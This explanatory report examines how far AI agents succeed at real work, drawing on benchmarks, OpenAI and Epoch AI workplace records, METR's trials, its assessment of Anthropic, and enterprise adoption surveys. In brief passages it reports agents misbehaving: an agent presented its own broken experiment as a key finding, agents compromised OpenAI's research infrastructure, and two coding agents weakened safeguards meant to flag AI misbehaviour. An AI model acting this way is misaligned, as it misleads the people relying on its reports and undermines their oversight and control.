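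The calculation assumes that the client recognises bad work. The evaluators' 11 minutes are a poor guide to how long a client would need, because the evaluators had the professional's version to compare the work with, which a client would not have. Faults also take longer to find as the work improves, so Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluation times to increase.

Epoch AI's staff ran into this problem when they tested agents on their own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied 65% of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. Every output in the test needed revision or would have been rejected. In one experiment, Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was studying could produce, so 22% of the runs returned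 no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, and a manager who read only the conclusions would have had no reason to doubt them.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that the two newest models also fell short of the standard for employees in this office, even though Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on freelance projects. Anthropic promotes Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D, hardware and motion design, which are prominent fields in the Remote Labor Index, so its gains may be larger there than elsewhere.

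### Whether the standard is too strict

Few employers need an agent to match a professional on an entire project. A designer could keep the agent's furniture layouts, discard its bathroom design and still save a day, but the project would count as a failure in the automation rate. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, made this point about GDPval at its launch, saying that people could use models to "offload some of their work". A small business that cannot afford a $600 video may also be happy with a rougher one for $50.

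The test also has no human baseline to show how strict it is, because nobody gave the same briefs to a second group of freelancers. A second group would surely have fallen short of the first on some briefs. A competent person should therefore not be expected to score 100%, and 41.3% may be closer to the human level than it looks.

This objection is stronger for the latest models than for the early ones. Common faults in 2025, such as eight-second videos and corrupt files, made the work worthless. The objection also applies better to work that can be divided into parts. Half a set of furniture layouts is still useful, but an experiment that was set up wrongly may have to be redone from the beginning.

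Epoch AI's experience suggests that agents can take over a small task well before they can do the larger job it belongs to. Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI has since partly automated that step in its daily work. Dropping it also made the test harder, so every model failed the remaining tasks partly because of how the staff chose them.

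## Records of agents doing real work inside organisations

Epoch AI's staff chose the tasks for their own test, but records of ordinary use cover whatever people give agents on a working day, including badly explained requests and jobs that turn out to be impossible. These requests have no prepared answers, so the organisation has to work out afterwards whether the agent succeeded.

The most detailed public records come from companies that build AI. Their staff get the newest models first, know how to use them and do much of their work in code, which suits agents. Most other organisations probably get worse results.

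### Requests from OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, covers everyone in the company's research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. OpenAI grouped the tasks these people gave to coding agents by how long a person would probably have needed to do them. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and did not plot figures based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

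Leaving out uncertain outcomes may make the agents look more competent than they are. A program that crashes is a clear failure, but a wrong analysis that nobody checks either has no clear outcome or looks like a success. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra presented missing answers as a key finding, and an automatic judge that read only the conclusions would probably have passed the work.

On 18 November OpenAI published a sequel with the same title, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

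| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the figures do not continue the September series. It also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. This could bias the trend in either direction. Researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder work, which lowers the success rate, but they also learn which requests to avoid, which raises it. OpenAI had reported in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, so the first effect may well be larger.

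Success varied even more by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring mostly means reading numbers and raising an alarm when one looks wrong, and a mistake in one check does not affect the next. Serving code has to fit a large existing system and run fast on particular chips. The 79% may also include many checks on runs that had no problems, in which case it is a poor measure of how often agents catch real faults.

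A success rate that counts only unaided work excludes many tasks in which agents were useful. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. Some of those agents would have failed without the intervention. Others might have succeeded on their own if the researcher had been more patient, and the data don't distinguish between these cases.

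OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. At the prices outside customers pay, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. These figures measure input, and EconoTimes notes that part of the later rise may come from a switch to more expensive models. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026 until one team stopped holding them, which is better evidence that the agents are useful.

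People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says research advances only when all its steps succeed together, so the steps that agents do badly will take up more of people's time as the others get faster.

Success rates also leave out damage, so an agent that completes its task counts as a success even if it causes harm along the way. On 20 July OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In October it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

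### Why company records fall so far below the benchmarks

Naam compared these records with METR's time horizons, using the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. METR had not measured many recent models, so he estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The benchmark-based estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, which he took from the model card (a technical summary published with a model) for Gemini 4 Argon.

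He also estimated that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The twelve-minute figure is compatible with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. Drawing METR's curve through OpenAI's two October results, placed at task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 16-minute estimate is far shorter than the tasks in either group, so it depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

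The choice of an 80% standard matters even more for Naam's claim that the gap is growing. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. OpenAI's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while its 80% horizon grew by less than a third. METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced nearly fourfold growth over the same period. By this rough estimate, the gap widened by about half at the 50% standard and tripled at the 80% standard. METR had warned that progress on long tasks can hold down the 80% horizon, so the gap is probably growing, but much more slowly than the 80% figures imply.

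One of the three replies Naam lists to his argument is that the index may be the wrong measure. This can be checked against METR's November update, which put the 50% horizon of recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week. If the 80% horizon is between an eighth and a quarter of that, as with earlier models, it is 5 to 10 hours. Naam's ratio of 33 implies about 6.6 hours, if it refers to the same 12 minutes. A direct measurement would therefore have given him much the same gap as the index did. However, 26.7 hours looks too high for Astra, so the ratios of 133 and 177 deserve less weight.

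Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies whose data Naam used. That could help explain the larger ratios, which compare OpenAI's and Google's agents with the best model from any company, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's record with what the benchmarks predict for its own models. Such a lead would account for at most the step from 33 to 133, a factor of four. Anthropic has not published comparable records, which Naam calls irresponsible.

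One reply is that researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, such as a speed-up that the hardware does not allow, whereas METR tries to remove broken tasks from its tests. An 80% standard is very sensitive to impossible tasks. Under the half-life model, an agent's 80% horizon falls by about half if 10% of its tasks are impossible. If 19.5% are impossible, it falls by a factor of 33, enough to account for all of Naam's ratio. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can succeed on 80% of the tasks, so there is no 80% horizon.

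Impossible tasks explain much less of the gap when the comparison uses success rates directly. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 5 hours should succeed at about 85% of tasks that take 2.8 hours, but OpenAI recorded 46%. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, the expected rate would fall from 85% to 68%, which accounts for 17 points of the 39-point gap. Explaining the whole gap would require almost half of the OpenAI researchers' requests to be impossible, which is hard to believe given how well they know the systems.

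Some of the remaining difference probably comes from how METR and OpenAI measure time. METR's contractors are new to the code base, while OpenAI estimates how long its tasks would take a person who may know the project well. In its original 2025 study, METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to resolve the same issues. A job that OpenAI counts as three hours could therefore count as fifteen or more on METR's scale. Adjusting for this would bring the two sets of horizons a good deal closer.

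The remaining difference is in the work itself. Newsroom America reports that the central open question about METR's chart is how far progress on tasks that a program can score carries over to work that is harder to check. OpenAI's spread from 79% to 25% suggests that it carries over unevenly even within one company. So Naam is right that a manager can't assume from a 40-hour horizon that an agent will complete 40-hour jobs, even if the factor of 33 comes mostly from the 80% standard and the different clocks.

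### Do agents save developers time?

An agent that succeeds at half of its tasks may still take up more of its user's time than it saves, because somebody has to write the request, wait, read the result and repair or discard it. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools save time, with 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, and the developers took 19% longer on the tasks where the tools were allowed.

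Before the trial, the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still wrongly believed that it had made them 20% faster. Agents at the time often wrote working code that a project could not accept as it stood, because it lacked tests, ignored the project's formatting or was poorly written. A developer who sees a working draft within a minute may well feel that most of the job is done, and not count the hour spent tidying it afterwards.

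Random assignment makes this strong evidence about those developers and tools, but it is weak evidence about anyone else. People who have worked on a project for years have the least to gain from a tool that starts without knowledge of it, and a newcomer might have saved time with the same agent. The trial also predates nearly every model in the tables above.

METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) includes the new data. Developers returning from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took about 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Taken at face value, these results are compatible with a useful gain or with none.

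METR did not think the results should be taken at face value, because by then many developers refused to work without AI. Some declined to join the trial because it would forbid AI for half of their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined told METR that they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI presumably helps most on those tasks, so the trial missed the cases that would have shown the largest time savings. Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. The true gain was therefore probably larger than the measured one, but the trial cannot show how much larger.

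The method that can correct for people's mistaken impressions stopped working at about the time the tools became good, and much of the evidence that replaced it comes from asking people for their impressions. For example, OpenAI's November report includes a survey in which the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. In May, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey in its review of an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on employees' views. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, given its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and the earlier finding that people answer such questions inaccurately.

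Counts of output can overstate gains in productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. Even if coding did become eight times faster, research would speed up by less, because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes half of the time and the other half stays the same, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

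### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A better measure of whether agents speed up AI research is whether the research produces better models sooner. METR tried to measure this by working inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

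METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and said that 1.3 times or 3 times would not surprise it. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

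That estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, which METR suggests may be because Anthropic's early scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The benchmarks are also close to saturation. Gregory Lewis's objection that such indices have no meaningful units also applies to the claim of "twice as fast".

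The figure also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the estimate in an earlier Anthropic document was about 1.7 and recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power that goes into a model) did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thought other causes had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Without people, AI could not yet make highly significant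 contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which could remove any non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The missing parts include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports one of the assessment's most consequential findings, that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check this finding because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

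METR's independence had limits as well. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

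However, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and did so prominently. Mowshowitz writes that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies the subject, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The team saw the data and reached a conclusion that surprised them, which is some evidence for it even though they can't share the data. But it is still a small group's judgement about a number that the public evidence places anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9.

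The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI is the plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it, though she took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold.

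### Two rewrites and two shops

Individual cases show more clearly what people do when agents work on large projects. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how Claude converted about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product.

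That is nearly 49,000 lines of the original program a day. An engineer would have to read more than one and a half lines every second to get through them in an eight-hour day. At that speed, engineers have to supervise by setting the rules for the conversion, running tests and looking into whatever fails, rather than by checking the code in the usual way.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, used agents to rebuild the software that runs its own coding agent, Copilot. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the project produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer led most of the work with a team's support, and put the AI cost at about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. METR's first trial gives reason for caution about the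 exact amount of time saved, but an error like the one in that trial would still leave a large saving.

Rewriting an existing program suits agents unusually well. The old version defines what the new one should do in almost every case, and anyone can run both on the same input and compare the results. Agents can also convert many parts of the program separately, and a mistake in one part usually makes a test fail, so the agent can correct the code. Long chains of steps are most likely to succeed under these conditions.

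The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* summarises eight cases in which OpenAI and academic partners had agents update and speed up ageing research programs. Small teams had often written these programs to support a single paper, without time for proper testing, so the originals may contain errors. The agents did much of the coding, and people's work shifted towards checking the results. Comparing a new program with the old one would not reveal errors copied from the original, and the agents could not judge whether the science was right.

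Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes a shop that an AI ran for Anthropic's employees. The AI took payments through the app Venmo but sometimes made up its account address, so the money could not reach it. When employees began asking for tungsten cubes, it stocked metal objects without looking up what they cost and sold them at a loss. It once told a customer that it would be waiting beside the shop in a navy blue blazer and a red tie. People still had to stock the shelves, and the employees enjoyed seeing what they could talk the AI into.

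None of these errors involved a difficult problem. Checking the price of tungsten is far easier than converting a page of Zig code, but no test failed when the agent didn't look up the price, and the loss appeared only in the accounts after the sale.

A later AI-run shop in San Francisco reportedly lost $62,000 in four months. The loss alone is weak evidence about the AI's competence, because new shops run by people often lose money at first and rent in San Francisco is high. Measuring how much the agent contributed to the loss would require separating the cost of opening any shop there from the cost of the agent's decisions, such as what to stock and how to price it.

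## Commercial deployment in 2025 and 2026: forecasts and outcomes

Most companies that use AI agents give them much smaller jobs than running a whole shop. Around the start of 2025, AI companies, consultants and analysts began forecasting how quickly ordinary businesses would adopt agents. Some of those forecasts have reached their deadlines, but they are difficult to check because survey estimates of the share of organisations using agents ranged from 11% to 96% in 2025 and early 2026.

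### The forecasts

Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* in January that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. His company, OpenAI, was about to sell an agent called Operator, which Fortune (2025) reported that month would be able to write code and book travel. Fortune also quoted Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who called agents "the new digital workforce" and expected them to create an industry worth trillions of dollars.

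Deloitte, a consulting firm that helps companies adopt AI, forecast that 25% of companies using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) would deploy agents by 2025, and 50% by 2027. TrendWatching's *Autonomous allies for all?* reports the forecast as 25% of US companies that use generative AI launching pilots or proofs of concept in 2025. That version is much easier to meet, because a pilot is only a limited trial.

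In June 2025, the technology research and advisory firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or weak risk controls (Gartner, 2025). The only survey data in the announcement came from a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, of whom 19% said their organisations had invested significantly in agents and 42% reported cautious investments. A poll about spending can't show how many projects will fail, so the 40% figure is best read as the analysts' judgement.

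In August, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise software applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Later in the same announcement, Gartner wrote "up to 40%", a weaker forecast because any smaller share would also satisfy it. Two months earlier, Gartner had expected 33% of enterprise software applications to include agentic AI by 2028. The two definitions may differ, but Gartner didn't explain in the announcement why the newer forecast was higher and two years sooner.

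Gartner's forecasts about cancelled projects and enterprise software can both come true. A company might abandon an agent it was building and then start using one added in an update to its accounting software. Gartner has a commercial interest in both forecasts because it sells advice on such decisions. In its August announcement, Gartner told software executives that they had three to six months to set a strategy for agents, and ended by advertising its own reports and conferences.

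### Where the adoption figures come from

In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software at organisations with at least 250 employees. It found that 75% were piloting or deploying some kind of AI agent, or had already deployed one. Fifteen percent were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which Gartner defined as tools that pursue a goal without human oversight.

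Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that 17% of organisations had deployed agents and more than 60% expected to do so within two years, based on its 2026 survey of chief information officers and technology executives. The article doesn't give the date of the survey responses, and the 17% figure could change a good deal within a year.

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in June and July 2025 for *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). Of these, 23% said their organisations were scaling agents, meaning expanding their use in at least one part of the business, and another 39% said their organisations were experimenting with them. No more than 10% reported scaling agents in any single function, such as marketing or manufacturing.

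The claim that 31% of companies have an agent in production has no clear origin. Digital Applied's *AI Agent Adoption 2026* (2026), a list of more than 120 statistics, credits it to S&P Global and McKinsey together in one place and to S&P alone in another. S&P's own published figure is that 58% of organisations were interested in agents, which does not show how many were using them. S&P Global (2025) reported that these organisations were "actively seeking opportunities" to use agents, while its announcement for a webinar described what is apparently the same 58% as "very interested" in exploring agents and assistants.

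Digital Applied's list also gives 12% as the average share of pilots that reach production across industries, which is impossible because its lowest figure for any industry is 29%. The 31% may still be about right, but there is no good reason to treat it as an S&P finding.

KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, put employee adoption of AI agents at large US banks at 56%, based on 100 banking leaders, in *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026). The figure for all 2,145 business leaders in 20 countries was 28%, up from 25% a quarter earlier, according to KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026). Some lists mislabel the 56%. For example, Enterprise DNA's *AI Agents Statistics (2026)* (2026) presents it as the figure for all 2,145 leaders.

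Even with the right label, the banking figure is odd, because it rose from 23% to 56% in three months. If KPMG surveyed about 100 banking leaders both times, that rise is far too large to be chance. Either bank employees changed their habits very quickly, KPMG reached a different mix of banks, or people understood the question differently.

Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026*, published in June, reports that three-quarters of enterprise leaders said they were adopting agents, but that only "a small minority" had them in meaningful production beyond "agentish" chatbots. The article gives no figure for that minority. Deloitte found in 2025 that 38% of organisations were piloting agents, 14% had agents ready to deploy and 11% were using them in production.

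At the high end of the range, Frontier Enterprise's *Enterprises mainstream agentic AI, but concerned about sprawl* reports a survey in which 96% of organisations were using agents "in some capacity". The software vendor OutSystems commissioned the survey, which covered 1,879 IT leaders in December 2025 and January 2026.

### One retailer in several surveys

Suppose a furniture retailer with 4,000 employees and annual revenue of $1.2 billion is testing an AI agent in one of its call centres. The agent looks up orders and proposes refunds, and a manager must approve each refund. The retailer has no other AI agents and no plans for any.

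| What the survey counts | Share of respondents | Does the retailer count? |
|---|---|---|
| Using agents "in some capacity" (OutSystems) | 96% | Yes |
| Piloting, deploying or having deployed some form of agent (Gartner) | 75% | Yes |
| Piloting agents (Deloitte) | 38% | Yes |
| Significant employee adoption of agents (KPMG) | 28% | No |
| Scaling agents in at least one function (Singla and colleagues) | 23% | No |
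| Having deployed agents (Gartner) | 17% | No |
| Considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents (Gartner) | 15% | No |
| Using agents in production (Deloitte) | 11% | No |

If the retailer then gives the same agent to all its call centres, three of the answers change from no to yes: it has deployed agents, it is using them in production and, while the expansion lasts, it is scaling them. The agent is no better at refunds than before. The retailer still isn't among the 15%, because a manager approves every payment.

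A supplier can change survey answers by renaming its software without changing what it does. Gartner uses the term "agent washing" for selling existing products, such as chatbots and assistants, as agents. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did, but its announcement gave no test for identifying them. If the retailer had only a chatbot that gave its opening hours, and the supplier renamed the chatbot an agent, the IT manager could honestly tell a surveyor that the company used an agent.

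AI Spectrum India's *KPMG Global Tech Report 2026* reports that 88% of organisations in another KPMG survey were "investing in" agents. That phrase is broad and could include a subscription for one department or the salary of someone hired to look into agents.

Most of these surveys also leave out small businesses. KPMG's worldwide survey covered only leaders who knew about their organisation's use of AI, at companies with at least $50 million in revenue. In a CrewAI survey described by Digital Commerce 360 (2026), all 500 senior executives, from organisations with at least 5,000 employees, planned to expand their use of agents that year. CrewAI sells software for building agents. A survey of businesses of every size would probably give lower figures.

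### Growth in 2026

Asking the same question twice avoids some of these problems, because a loose definition affects both answers. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* repeated the previous year's survey in May and June 2026 with 1,719 people. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40%. Among smaller ones it stayed at 22%. Since 36% of the respondents worked for the larger organisations, the overall share was roughly 28%, compared with 23% a year earlier. This growth is real but slow compared with the improvement in the models over the same year.

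Surveys taken three months apart are harder to interpret. In KPMG's US survey, 55% of large companies were deploying agents in the first quarter of 2026 and 53% in the second, while the share coordinating several agents across workflows doubled from 9% to 18%. But KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026) had already put the worldwide share coordinating several agents at 27% in the first quarter. The more likely explanation is that people in different countries understood the question differently, although US companies could be that far behind the rest of the world.

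Surveys of AI use in general also show growth. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026), which draws partly on a special survey of purchasing managers, reports that adoption and planned investment were still increasing in every region and sector it tracks. The report is a useful check on surveys by companies that sell AI or advice about it, but a business that uses AI does not necessarily use agents.

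Reported effects on profit, however, have barely changed. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents credited AI of any kind with some effect on operating profit, compared with 39% a year earlier. The share who said it had brought significant value and at least 5% of operating profit stayed at about 6%. KPMG's *Growing adoption signals progress as cost visibility and accountability drive AI value* (2026) found that only 7% of organisations said they had an established return on their investment, although 76% of leaders in the same survey said AI was delivering meaningful value.

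Individuals were more positive about AI's effect on their own work. Eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents said it had made them more productive, though the developers in METR's first trial wrongly believed the same. Real productivity gains may also not increase profit, for example if an analyst finishes a report by lunchtime and the company doesn't use the free afternoon for anything valuable.

### Coding and customer service

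Software development is among the areas where agents have spread fastest. One likely reason is that code is easy to check. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents in 2026 said their organisations were scaling coding agents, rising to 31% at larger companies. Nearly a third said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the equivalent with coding agents. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* describes coding as the "proving ground" for agents.

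In 2026, however, McKinsey's respondents most often credited AI with lower costs in supply chain management, service operations (which include customer service) and manufacturing. Software engineering had dropped out of the top three since the previous year. Companies may be using cheaper coding to build more software, which would leave their software budgets unchanged. Coding agents are also expensive to run, and the small group of companies that profit most from AI were about three times as likely as others to say that costs limited their use of these agents.

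In customer service, the best evidence of growth comes from sales figures. Enterprise DNA, citing the broadcaster CNBC, reports that the business software company Salesforce's annualised revenue from its agent product, Agentforce, reached $1.2 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year. That was 205% more than a year earlier, which implies growth from about $390 million. Companies also use Agentforce for sales and other work. Enterprise DNA also reports that more than 4,000 customers of Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, were using at least one of its agents, twice as many as a quarter earlier.

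Revenue is stronger evidence than survey answers, because a company has to want a product enough to pay for it. But revenue doesn't measure how many customer problems the agents solved. A company might also buy agents as part of a larger contract and hardly use them.

Customer service suits AI agents partly because a person can take over. If an agent can't find an order, it can pass the customer to an employee, and the company loses only a few minutes. A company might let an agent answer questions long before letting it issue refunds, which are harder to undo.

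### Consumer agents

Personal agents have taken longer to reach a wide audience than Altman's forecast might have suggested. Operator was due in January 2025. OpenAI launched its later personal agents, Dots, in September 2026 for customers on its more expensive plans, and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026), a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and can start doing so without being asked.

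Meta's competing agent, Muse, gained users quickly. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as the source for a figure of more than 10 million accounts set up in the US and Canada within a month and a half. This is good evidence that people want to try a personal agent, but weak evidence that the agents are competent, because an account counts the same whether its owner asked for a restaurant once and never came back or lets Muse pay their bills.

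Consumers also lack some of the protections companies have. The retailer in the example can require a manager to approve every refund. Consumers could approve every purchase themselves, but they would then gain much less from an agent. Without that check, they may not discover a mistake until the parcel arrives. The number of people who let an agent spend money without asking would therefore be more informative than the number of accounts.

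### Unreliable agents or unready companies

There are two common explanations for why few of the many companies that have tried agents rely on them. One is that the agents make too many mistakes. In June 2025 Gartner said that current models could not achieve complex business goals by themselves or follow subtle instructions over time. In its survey of software managers, only 19% had high or complete trust in their suppliers' protection against hallucinations (statements a model has made up). By 2026 Gartner still considered fully autonomous agents unready for most business uses. This fits the results from simulated offices such as AutomationBench, where the best agents still failed nearly half of the workflows.

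The other explanation is that companies aren't ready. Forrester argues that the technology works but companies lack what they need to use it, such as shared registers of their agents, separate identities and permissions for each agent, and records that would satisfy an auditor. As evidence that the technology works, it cites agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor that run for days or months. All three build AI themselves, so other companies, such as insurers, may not get the same results.

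Surveys by companies that sell agents mostly support the second explanation. The main obstacles in Anthropic's survey were connecting agents to existing systems (46%), access to good data (42%) and getting staff to change how they work (39%). Among the ten factors behind successful projects in Salesforce's survey, clean data and a narrow task tied for first at 36%, only slightly ahead of model quality at around 30%. Both companies also have a reason to prefer findings that attribute the problem to customers.

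Gartner (2025) surveyed 413 managers of marketing technology, who reported problems with suppliers' agents and with their own organisations at similar rates. Of those with agents in pilots or production, 45% said that suppliers' agents fell short of the promised performance. Half of the managers said their organisations lacked the technical systems and data that agents need, and half said they were short of technical staff.

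Between McKinsey's two surveys, adoption of agents rose by 13 percentage points at large companies but did not rise at small ones, even though both could buy the same models and those models had improved greatly. This suggests that unreliable agents were not the only obstacle to adoption. Large companies have more engineers, money and data, which probably made the difference. The evidence is indirect, though, because small companies may also have less work that suits agents.

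OpenAI's research staff are at the opposite extreme, since hardly any organisation could be readier for agents. Yet in October 2026, agents completed only 46% of the researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help, which unreadiness can't explain. The researchers kept using agents heavily anyway, so a high failure rate doesn't rule out wide use where people know what to delegate and can recognise a bad result.

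The two explanations are connected, because a company with good tests, clear records and someone to call when an agent gets stuck can use a less reliable agent than a company without them. Many companies lack these things. In KPMG's second-quarter survey, only 35% of organisations had very clear rules about when people should review or override an AI's output. In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and IT leaders in August and September 2025, 42% thought their strategy was highly prepared for AI, but only 30% thought so of their handling of risk.

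Better preparation goes together with better results. In KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026), based on a survey in July and August, 65% of organisations with an established return on AI had a company-wide system for managing it, compared with 10% of those still experimenting. In the previous survey, 14% of organisations whose chief executive was accountable for AI decisions reported an established return, compared with 4% of others. Neither comparison shows which came first. A company whose AI already makes money has good reason to build a system for managing it, and its chief executive has more reason to accept responsibility for it.

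Cost is a further obstacle, and it makes the other two worse. In KPMG's second-quarter survey, 49% of organisations had delayed or scaled back agents because the costs had begun to outweigh the value. McKinsey found that running costs limited AI use at only about 20% of organisations, but it asked about AI in general. Failed attempts add to the cost, but a company that doesn't track its spending may not notice. Only 35% of the organisations KPMG surveyed could fully see what their AI cost to run.

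### Scoring the forecasts

Gartner forecast in June 2025 that AI agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year.

| Forecast | Deadline | Score in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may join the workforce and change companies' output (Altman) | End of 2025 | Untestable |
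| 25% of companies using generative AI pilot agents (Deloitte, as TrendWatching reports it) | End of 2025 | Met |
| 25% of companies using generative AI deploy agents (Deloitte) | End of 2025 | Undecided |
| 40% of enterprise applications include agents (Gartner) | End of 2026 | Undecided |
| Companies cancel over 40% of agent projects (Gartner) | End of 2027 | Undecided |
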